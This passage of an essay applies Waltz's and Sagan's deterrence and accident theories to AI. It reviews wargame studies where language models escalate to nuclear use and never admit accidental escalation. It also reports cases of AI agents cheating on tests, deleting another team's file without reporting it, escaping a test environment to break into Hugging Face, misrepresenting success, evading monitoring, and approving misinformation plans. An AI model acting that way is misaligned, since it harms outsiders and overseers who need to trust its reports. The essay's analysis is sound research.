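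Some RAND researchers would rather make countries better able to withstand a rival's success. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on developments that steadied the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. This approach is closer to Waltz's theory than MAIM is. Like a country with a second-strike force, a country that could survive a rival's AI breakthrough would have less reason to attack on doubtful evidence, for instance by bombing a data centre.

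## Do language models behave like Waltz's cautious states in a crisis?

Waltz expected caution from any government that could see what it stood to lose, whatever its other qualities. Researchers have tested a version of this claim on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by having them play national leaders in simulated crises. Most of the simulations give the model a rival that can retaliate, which is the situation where Waltz's argument should apply. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models may still shape the advice that leaders receive.

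Two studies from 2024 began this line of work. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run rival nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the models' peaceful actions outnumbered their hostile ones. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed. All these models are now obsolete, but the comparison with experts is still useful because most later studies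 lack one.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. The models led two fictional powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 and a much larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne gave the models 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. He scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

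He also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the lowest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

The models were far less cautious than Waltz's states. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. The opponent stepped down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up. After actual nuclear use, the share was 18% in his main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in his appendix. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions.

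The three models played very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but it often went further than announced once nuclear weapons came into play. It threatened cities in most of its games and never attacked them. Gemini kept to its announcements only half the time, and it made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 changed most from one game to another, depending on whether the scenario had a deadline:

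| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Appearances in which it used nuclear weapons | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |

On Payne's scale, 450 is the first use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and followed through, so its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. When it faced a deadline, it struck late, after its opponents had stopped taking its warnings seriously.

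Deterrence theorists usually want threats to be credible, since a rival that believes a threat should back down. When Claude Sonnet 4 played a copy of itself, each side rated the other highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. Payne calls this a credibility trap. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. These are single games, but they suggest that what each side credibly intends matters more than how credible it is.

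In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear forces and still lost to both of its rivals. This result fits Waltz's argument about nuclear weapons better than Payne allows, because Waltz thought a larger arsenal added very little once both sides could retaliate. Payne instead treats the result as a challenge to Waltz's general theory of international politics, in which material power has a large effect on outcomes.

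### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, or 86%. This figure mostly reflects Payne's settings. If each nuclear-level action carries a 10% risk, twenty such actions will include at least one accident about 88% of the time. The models' reactions are more informative. After the accidents, which occurred on 46 turns, no model told its opponent that it had escalated unintentionally, although Payne's prompts had raised the possibility. India, by contrast, blamed a malfunction when it fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022. Gemini wrote after one accident that it would exploit its new reputation for recklessness. Opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression.

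Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened because the program, applying the accident rule, raised the model's chosen action to the top of the scale. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning before a strategic strike in one game, and a series of tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets" in the other. It had tried to stop just short of catastrophe, which is safe only if nothing goes wrong, and Sagan attacked that assumption.

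The accidents in Payne's games were generated at random, though, rather than by an organization's habits or rivalries. The games therefore show what an accident can do in a crisis but give little evidence of how often AI systems would cause one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an experiment closer to Sagan's worry about unauthorized use. Xu and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with twelve models and found that models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that models with better reasoning were no safer.

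### What did the models have to lose?

In Payne's game, the side that took the more forceful action each turn gained territory, and the bigger the gap between the two actions, the more it gained. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but dead civilians and ruined cities did not affect the score. A concession usually lost territory and brought no benefit that counted towards the score, so it is not very surprising that players trying to win never made one.

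A deadline can make a player like the desperate ruler in the worked example of Waltz's argument, who can be deterred only if the chance of retaliation is above (G + D)/(G + L). If a player is behind on the last turn, it loses the game whether it does nothing or suffers retaliation, so the two losses, D and L, are equal. The threshold is then 100%, and no uncertain threat can deter the player. GPT-5.2 produced similar reasoning on the last turn of a race for minerals, describing nuclear use as extremely dangerous but adding that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

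GPT-5.2's aggression under a deadline is thus what rational deterrence theory predicts for a player with nothing left to lose. Its earlier restraint is harder to explain from the rules, because it made the model lose every game without a deadline that it played against another model. Payne traces this restraint to training.

Two scenarios also removed conditions that Waltz had attached to his argument. In one, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Second-strike forces are meant to rule out that situation. In the other, the enemy was trying to overthrow the player's government, and the prompt included the line "all options must be considered". Waltz had assumed that nobody would push a nuclear state that far. All three cases of all-out nuclear war occurred in these two scenarios.

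Payne's games also began in the middle of a crisis, with one side assigned the role of aggressor. Much of deterrence happens earlier, when a government decides not to start a crisis with a nuclear rival, so these games can't be used to count the crises that nuclear weapons prevented. The 25% figure also lacks a baseline, because it is unclear how often opponents would have de-escalated without a nuclear threat.

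### Changing the aim of the game

Based on earlier studies, League and Dawson (2026) expected the AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* to escalate. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, and let the players choose their own aims. The countries avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In a third version, Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

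League and Dawson concluded that the aim of the game may matter more than the character of the model. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had offered a different explanation, that models learn from texts with plenty of coercion and deterrence theory but few examples of de-escalation. Both may be right, since an order to win could bring out what a model has learned from such texts. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so they can't tell which difference explains why their first games were so much calmer than his. Still, those first games, in which two nuclear states had no order to prevail and stayed at peace, came closer to Waltz's picture than Payne's did.

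Changing the payoffs also changes how often models fight. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which agents built on four models repeatedly chose either to attack or to do nothing. An agent's best outcome was attacking a passive rival, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. War broke out in 65% of the basic two-player games. It fell to 42.5% when the agents could exchange messages, even though their promises were not binding.

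When Chupilkin told the agents that there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Game theorists would expect this from perfectly rational players. In the tenth round, the players have no future peace to protect, so both attack. Knowing that, both have reason to attack in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The models did respond to incentives, as Waltz thought states do. But Chupilkin's game rewards a successful surprise attack with the best outcome, which a player could not get against a rival with second-strike capability.

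Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the possibility of retaliation. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest for a fictional resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, its leaders expected to win, and a launch would destroy its rival and win the game at no risk. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike. The table shows how often five of the models launched, over 30 runs in English for each situation.

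| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Models from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek behaved much like GPT-5.2. When a model did hold back, it can't have been for fear of retaliation, because it faced none. Its restraint looks more like the nuclear taboo that Tannenwald described.

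If so, the taboo is fragile. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out all its reasoning in English, its launch rate in the game it was already winning rose from 40% to 93%. When he kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. The prompts didn't mention morality or civilians, but the model often brought them up when it reasoned in Japanese. A government's view of whether to destroy a country would not normally depend on the language its officials used to discuss it.

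### The same question, different answers

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark of Jensen and colleagues replaces the game with separate questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war. Varying the countries and adding sentences that raised the pressure expanded the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

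In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

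These models look much more like Waltz's cautious states than Payne's players do. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's tournament, Touchent's experiment and the benchmark. It used nuclear weapons in every tournament game with a deadline and almost every time Touchent offered it a free victory, but in fewer than 2% of its answers on the benchmark, where it had no score to improve.

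The benchmark also covers nuclear proliferation, on which Waltz and Sagan gave opposite advice. When asked whether a country such as Japan or Ukraine should pursue nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. When asked how to respond to another country's nuclear programme, no model chose the most forceful option in more than 9% of its answers. Most answers favoured the middle option. In one scenario, the most forceful option was a military attack on the nuclear facilities and the middle option was covert sabotage.

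The instability mentioned earlier weakens this reassuring picture. Given the same facts, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, it recommended no escalation in at least one run and a nuclear threat or strike in another.

Rational deterrence theory assumes that a state ranks the possible outcomes and keeps to its ranking, so a rival can work out which threats will restrain it. The state may still choose differently from one occasion to the next when two options seem about equally good. But Waltz argued that the decision whether to risk nuclear war is not close. In the worked example, even a 1% chance of retaliation was enough to settle it. An adviser who finds the choice that clear should give the same answer every time.

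The inconsistency mostly concerns threats, which Waltz's theory doesn't forbid, so it weakens the case for predictability more than the case for nuclear restraint. It would matter more if the decision to use the weapons were even slightly random. If a model used them in 1% of grave crises regardless of what its rival threatened in return, the rival's threats could no more prevent those attacks than they could prevent one of Sagan's accidents.

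A developer could reduce the randomness by asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer. If a model picks a nuclear option in 20% of runs, it will do so in at least three out of five runs only about 6% of the time. But voting can't correct a consistent bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer in all five runs on 72% of the escalation prompts, more often than any other model, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

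The average share of nuclear options also depended on the country, at 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may be partly sensible, since nuclear states have different policies. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's share of nuclear options by about eight percentage points. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland and found that framing the scenario around coercion raised the rate of escalation from 10.7% to 28.6%.

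The results of an informal test of newer models are harder to explain by deterrence. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) described a country that could save 1,000 of its civilians only with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but struck 27 times when they were Iranian and 26 times when they were Russian. If fear of retaliation had guided it, it should have been much more reluctant to strike Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads, than Iran, which has none. Fitoussi did not find the same pattern in the larger Claude Opus 5.5, so it may be specific to one model.

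### Do these results refute Waltz?

Payne had only 21 games, which is a problem for some of the findings but not for others. His claim about credibility rests on single games. The evidence that deadlines affected GPT-5.2 is stronger. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a three in a thousand chance of a split as lopsided as one in six appearances against eight in eight. That calculation treats the appearances as independent, although two of them come from the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. Payne also acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in more than the deadline.

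Fixed lists of options might also make models more likely to choose force. Jensen and colleagues tested this by repeating some prompts with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine or qualify the listed options. Only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed across all subjects had a nuclear element. A fixed list may therefore prevent some conditional or diplomatic answers, but it can't explain the lack of concessions in Payne's tournament, because his list included eight concessions.

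League and Dawson point out that wargames also give human players a strong bias towards action, which real leaders don't share to the same degree. But the experts in Lamparth's study were also playing a game, and they could still be less aggressive than the models. This suggests that the game setting alone didn't explain the models' aggression, at least in 2024.

Payne hopes that such simulations can help strategists probe the stability of deterrence. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, is much more doubtful, particularly about open-ended wargames in which a model both plays a side and determines the results. He argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit, but he would use them to expose failures in the models. This seems the better use, because a simulated leader's decision to fire a nuclear weapon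 to gain territory on a scoreboard is little evidence of what a real leader would do.

The simulations do not refute Waltz's argument about states, because it needs a ruler who would suffer from retaliation, and these experiments mostly left the suffering out. They are still relevant to AI agents, because a purchasing agent doesn't suffer when its company loses a customer, just as GPT-5.2 didn't suffer when it lost an imaginary city. Waltz could assume rulers already knew that losing a city was bad. With an agent, a developer or user has to account for such losses in its training or instructions, and the agent then has to give them enough weight against its goal. On the benchmark, training seems to have restrained the models somewhat, as fear restrains a ruler. In Payne's and Touchent's games, an instruction or a scoring rule often overcame that restraint.

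A small change to Touchent's experiment would measure how much weight a model gives to retaliation. He could give Alpha's rival a few hidden warheads, tell the model the chance that one would destroy an Alphan city, and raise that chance step by step while keeping everything else the same. Suppose a model stops launching once the chance passes r. If it has nothing to lose by waiting, r is G/(G + L), where G is the value it places on the prize and L is the value it places on the city, so L is 1/r − 1 times G. A model that stopped at 1% would value the city at 99 times the prize, as Waltz would expect of a government. A model that kept launching until the chance reached 50% would value them equally, and Waltz's argument would give no reason to trust it with the weapons.

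## Do AI agents and the firms that run them fail as organizations do?

In Payne's tournament, each model played a leader on its own, and a random rule in his program produced the accidents. Sagan wrote about accidents that came from the ordinary work of armed services. Most AI agents also do ordinary work, such as writing software, and records of that work are a better place than the tournament to look for the habits Sagan described.

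### Meeting the measure and missing the task

Sagan's theory predicts goal displacement, as when an air force focuses on how many bombers it has and neglects whether they would survive an attack. AI researchers call a similar failure reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the user wanted.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, records how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage that several software teams shared. The agent met this goal by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

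| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large mean that goal displacement isn't inevitable in AI agents, and some developers have clearly reduced it. But even a low rate per task makes cheating likely over many tasks. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of tasks has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 similar tasks. At 4.1%, the chance is about 98%.

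Forbidding an agent to cheat and threatening it with failure can reduce cheating without ending it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises. With no warning, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under that prompt, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Waltz could cite this fall as support, although the prompt combined a threat with clearer rules and either might have caused it. Sagan could respond that some cheating remained, that the warnings made four models cheat more, and that others moved from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test.

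AI models and air forces focus on a score or a count for different reasons. Officers keep counting bombers because budgets and promotions depend on the count, and they will resist a change. A model has no career to protect, and it probably pursues the score because its training rewarded that. A developer who finds the fault can change the rewards and retrain the model.

### What gets lost between agents

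Sagan also expected trouble between the parts of an organization. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 logs from seven systems in which several language models divide up a job. The teams failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, depending on the system. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types and attributed most of them more to badly specified roles and poor coordination than to weak models. Redesigning a team while keeping the same model raised its success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points. They cite Perrow to support their view that even capable members will fail in a badly designed organization.

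Those models are out of date, but coordination was still poor in 2026. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) had teams of agents gather resources, meet at a shared site and build something together. The teams scored about 6% whether the setting was easy, medium or hard, apparently because they coordinated too badly for the difficulty to matter. Larger models did not reliably do better.

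Some of these faults are easy to fix. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models from seven providers and found that simple changes to the prompts removed part of the performance loss from working together. Written roles and standard procedures prevent many design faults, according to *ToMAS* (2026), but agents still misjudge what their teammates know or intend.

Sagan worried about organizations that work well enough to do harm, whereas a team that can't build anything is mostly a nuisance. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines teams closer to the kind he worried about. Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. In one, the task was to raise a regional bank's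 profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The other two were software jobs. One was to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, when false stories attracted more. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

The teams served the business goal better than the single agents did, but broke more of the ethical rules that Anthropic publishes for its models. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters who did not know who had written each consulting proposal gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

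The logs show how this may have happened. A manager agent split up the job, and an agent whose only task was to prepare financial projections didn't consider who might be hurt. Some agents objected by email, but the others ignored them and then left them off later emails. In one run of the news job, an agent proposed a strategy that would maximize misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

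Sagan explained such failures by limited attention and by rivalry between units. These agents shared one goal and had no budgets to defend, so narrow attention and the division of labour were enough to cause failures even without rivalry.

But it also depends heavily on the model. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below single agents' scores for an older and a newer version of Claude.

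| Job | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model almost closed the gap in two jobs and left it unchanged in the third. OpenAI's models showed a gap in only some scenarios. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consulting teams with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, but these differences had little effect. This is some evidence against an explanation based on organization, since changing the lines of communication mattered less than changing the team's members.

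### A habit in the wrong place

In Cuba in 1962, Soviet crews revealed their missiles by laying them out as they did in the Soviet Union. A similar habit may have begun the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. This account combines reporting from the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (2026) with *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

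1. OpenAI was testing a group of agents on cybersecurity tasks in a closed environment.
2. The agents went looking for the answers to the test.
3. They got out of the environment by exploiting several security flaws in sequence.
4. They broke into Hugging Face's live systems, still in search of the answers.

Getting around barriers is a useful habit in a hacking test but a crime outside it. In 1962, NORAD officers mistook an exercise for a real attack, whereas these agents carried an exercise into the real world. They were following a routine in the wrong place if they didn't recognize that they had left the test. If they did recognize it, the case is closer to goal displacement, because they put a high score ahead of the boundary they crossed.

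*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports similar incidents in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations". *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the research group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone. These agents look more like the Malmstrom officers who rigged their missiles, and whoever altered the evidence afterwards, than like Soviet crews following a manual.

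*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a rough estimate of how often coding agents misbehave, which a catalogue of bad cases can't provide. In 8,600 real coding sessions, agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% and evaded monitoring in about 2%, though some sessions may count toward both figures. Some agents claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not.

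### Are agent systems complex and tightly coupled?

Perrow expected serious accidents only where a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems meet both conditions. The makers of these systems can't fully explain how they reach an output, and networked systems can act faster than a person can intervene. Like Sagan, Maas thought that extra safeguards could themselves cause accidents, and that designers and operators have goals other than safety. He added that nobody may know what a near miss looks like in an AI system, so its operators may get little warning of an accident.

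Maas allowed for exceptions. A court that uses an algorithm to advise on sentences acts slowly enough to catch some errors. In healthcare or transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, which encourages them to share what they learn. He thought neither exception would hold under competition, least of all in war.

An argument about AI systems in general can't settle the matter for a particular one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow to a deployment requires an account of how its parts interact. The consulting teams in Shen's experiment were complex, since nobody had planned for them to drop the objectors from their emails. But they were loosely coupled, because in practice a client would read the proposal before acting on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been both complex and tightly coupled, because several flaws combined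 in a way OpenAI had not foreseen and the agents moved from one flaw to the next on their own.

Coupling is therefore partly the owner's choice. A company can make its purchasing agent wait an hour before each payment, which gives someone time to notice a mistake. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), drawing on Maas, similarly suggests limiting an AI system's autonomy, speed and role in important services. But a slower agent is less useful. Spreading the work over several agents has a drawback too. Williams and Yampolskiy note that decentralizing a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex.

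Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, drew on the rival theory to argue that in high-risk uses the AI and the people around it must work together as a high-reliability organization. Such an organization would have to do more than improve its models, because Perrow's accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI developers often confuse making a system work better with making it safer.

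### Would the firms report their mistakes?

High reliability depends on learning from mistakes, and Sagan found that blame kept soldiers from reporting them. Maas expected AI companies to have the same problem. An engineer working towards a release date has little reason to report an anomaly that looks minor, and a company may fear that sharing details of an incident would reveal to rivals how its system works.

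Barkett and colleagues, who cite Sagan, compare AI companies with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but every safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and it can happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule. Barkett and colleagues think the same conditions exist at AI companies, where competition speeds up releases and safety findings may not reach the people who make the decisions.

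They concede that the evidence, such as repeated changes to companies' safety policies, would also fit companies that are learning. They suggest checking whether a company's revisions follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest slipping standards. Nobody has done this yet.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits both readings. It published a report on the Hugging Face break-in the month after it happened. But *Worse Together* (2026), a study of agent teams, cites a September Reuters story about OpenAI agents that had hijacked a German website that spring. Reuters described the incident as previously undisclosed.

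American states have begun to require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. New York's officials should therefore usually hear of an incident sooner, but the company will have had less time to find out what went wrong.

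The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen models or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophe, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent's deletion of another team's file would not qualify. The Hugging Face break-in might, but only if the agents' escape counted as deception of that kind. Sagan's best evidence came from near misses that hurt nobody, and an AI company could legally keep most such cases secret.

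Fines may encourage companies to read the definition narrowly. Barkett and colleagues would add an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for learning from incidents, like the one used in American aviation. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University favour adapting the adverse-event reporting long used in healthcare and transport, with reports from users as well as developers. Both systems would collect more reports of minor cases. California's law also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These measures help with the silence Sagan described, but only if an employee has noticed the problem and is willing to report it.

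### What software can do that armies cannot

Waltz's side has a better reply here than it had for nuclear forces, because AI agents are easier to study and correct. Shen and colleagues could run each software job 50 times, then change the model and run it again, but nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis. Software also leaves records that people can search later for problems they weren't looking for at the time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), used an AI tool to search old test logs for cheating and had people confirm what it found. A developer that corrects a model can replace every copy it runs, whereas an army has to retrain one crew after another.

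Testing also removes much of the uncertainty about rare accidents. It would take thousands of years to show that a nuclear arsenal's annual risk of an accidental attack is below 0.01%. By the same method, a developer could show that an agent fails in fewer than 0.01% of tasks by running 30,000 tests without a failure, perhaps within days. The result would hold only for tasks like those tested, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had gone outside their test.

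Logs help only if someone reads them properly. NIST warned that its tool could miss cases of cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from the hacking benchmark he used, far below his own figure. The figures aren't directly comparable, since he counted only successful attempts and tested newer models, but the difference is large enough to make a log with no detected cheating less reassuring. Asking the agents is no substitute for reading the logs, because most of the five models that AISI caught cheating on cybersecurity tasks would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

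Sharing the record with other agents can even spread the fault. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents could see what their teammates had submitted. The experiments used six models and 20,111 agents, which rarely cheated when they worked alone. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

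People in a good high-reliability organization learn from a rejected shortcut what to avoid, but many of Vaid's agents learned how to cheat. A company could keep the full record for its human staff and remove rejected work from what the agents see. That would be much easier than changing what soldiers tell one another, but someone has to know that it is necessary.

### From loss to conflict

Sagan was trying to explain wars, whereas most of these failures caused a loss without starting a conflict. Hammond and colleagues distinguish between miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The teams that Cemri and Shen studied had common goals, so their failures were miscoordination. Shen and colleagues attribute an agent's approval of a teammate's bad proposal to deference. The approval can look like collusion, but the reviewer gained nothing by it.

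*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Agents may "fail incompetently" because they are unreliable, or "fail competently" by pursuing their own goals at the expense of the whole system. Many of the failures it describes are incompetent ones. Better models and team design should reduce these failures, but they might make agents with opposing goals more effective opponents.

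User reports provide little evidence about conflict between agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints, of which 622 involve destructive actions and 237 involve unauthorized access. None of its categories is for fights between agents, partly because each complaint usually comes from one person describing what their own agent did.

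A mistake starts a conflict only if it harms someone else, the other side's agent takes it for an attack, and that agent is able and allowed to retaliate. If each step had a one-in-ten chance once the previous one had happened, one mistake in a thousand would lead to a conflict. These figures are invented, and the evidence for the three steps is very uneven. The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can harm outsiders. The best evidence that another agent would see an accident as deliberate comes from Payne's simulated crises. There is hardly any evidence on whether that agent would then retaliate in ordinary work. Gray Swan's file-deletion scenario, for example, measures what one agent does to another team's work and stops before the other team can respond.

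## What changes when there are many fast agents built from the same models?

Even if mistakes very rarely start a conflict between any two agents, the risk adds up when thousands of agents deal with one another. Waltz and Sagan argued about a handful of states that took years to build their arsenals. AI agents may be far more numerous, act within seconds and run on the same few models.

### Half a million pairs

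A group of n states or agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, the eighteen that Waltz thought might exist someday would form 153, and a thousand agents would form 499,500.

Suppose each pair has a one-in-a-million chance each day of a mistaken escalation, in which one side takes an accident for an attack and hits back. This figure is invented. Nine states form 36 pairs, so we would expect one such escalation about every 76 years. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so the chance of at least one escalation on any given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^499,500, or about 39%.

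The number of accidents of the kind Sagan worries about therefore grows much faster than the number of agents. But this may not matter if each clash is small. The steel companies' arbitration cost the two sides $40,000 in total. If every escalation ended that way, a thousand companies would have about one case every two days, at an average cost of $20 per company per day. Many companies would pay that for the work the agents do. A nuclear escalation could kill millions of people, so 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states are more worrying than half a million pairs of purchasing agents.

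Most pairs of agents would also never interact. If each agent dealt with only ten others, 1,000 agents would make 5,000 pairs, and the daily chance of an escalation would fall to about 0.5%. Large numbers might help deterrence, because an agent that cheats one partner could lose the business of everyone who hears about it.

Small clashes become dangerous when one leads to another through the network effects Hammond and colleagues warned of. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads through connected agents and does more harm than that agent could alone. For example, an agent that loses a payment in one dispute may then miss a payment it owes to someone else, whose agent freezes its account.

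Suppose each clash causes R further clashes on average. If R is below 1, a single clash leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) clashes, counting the first. That is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the chain can keep growing until no agents are left to draw in.

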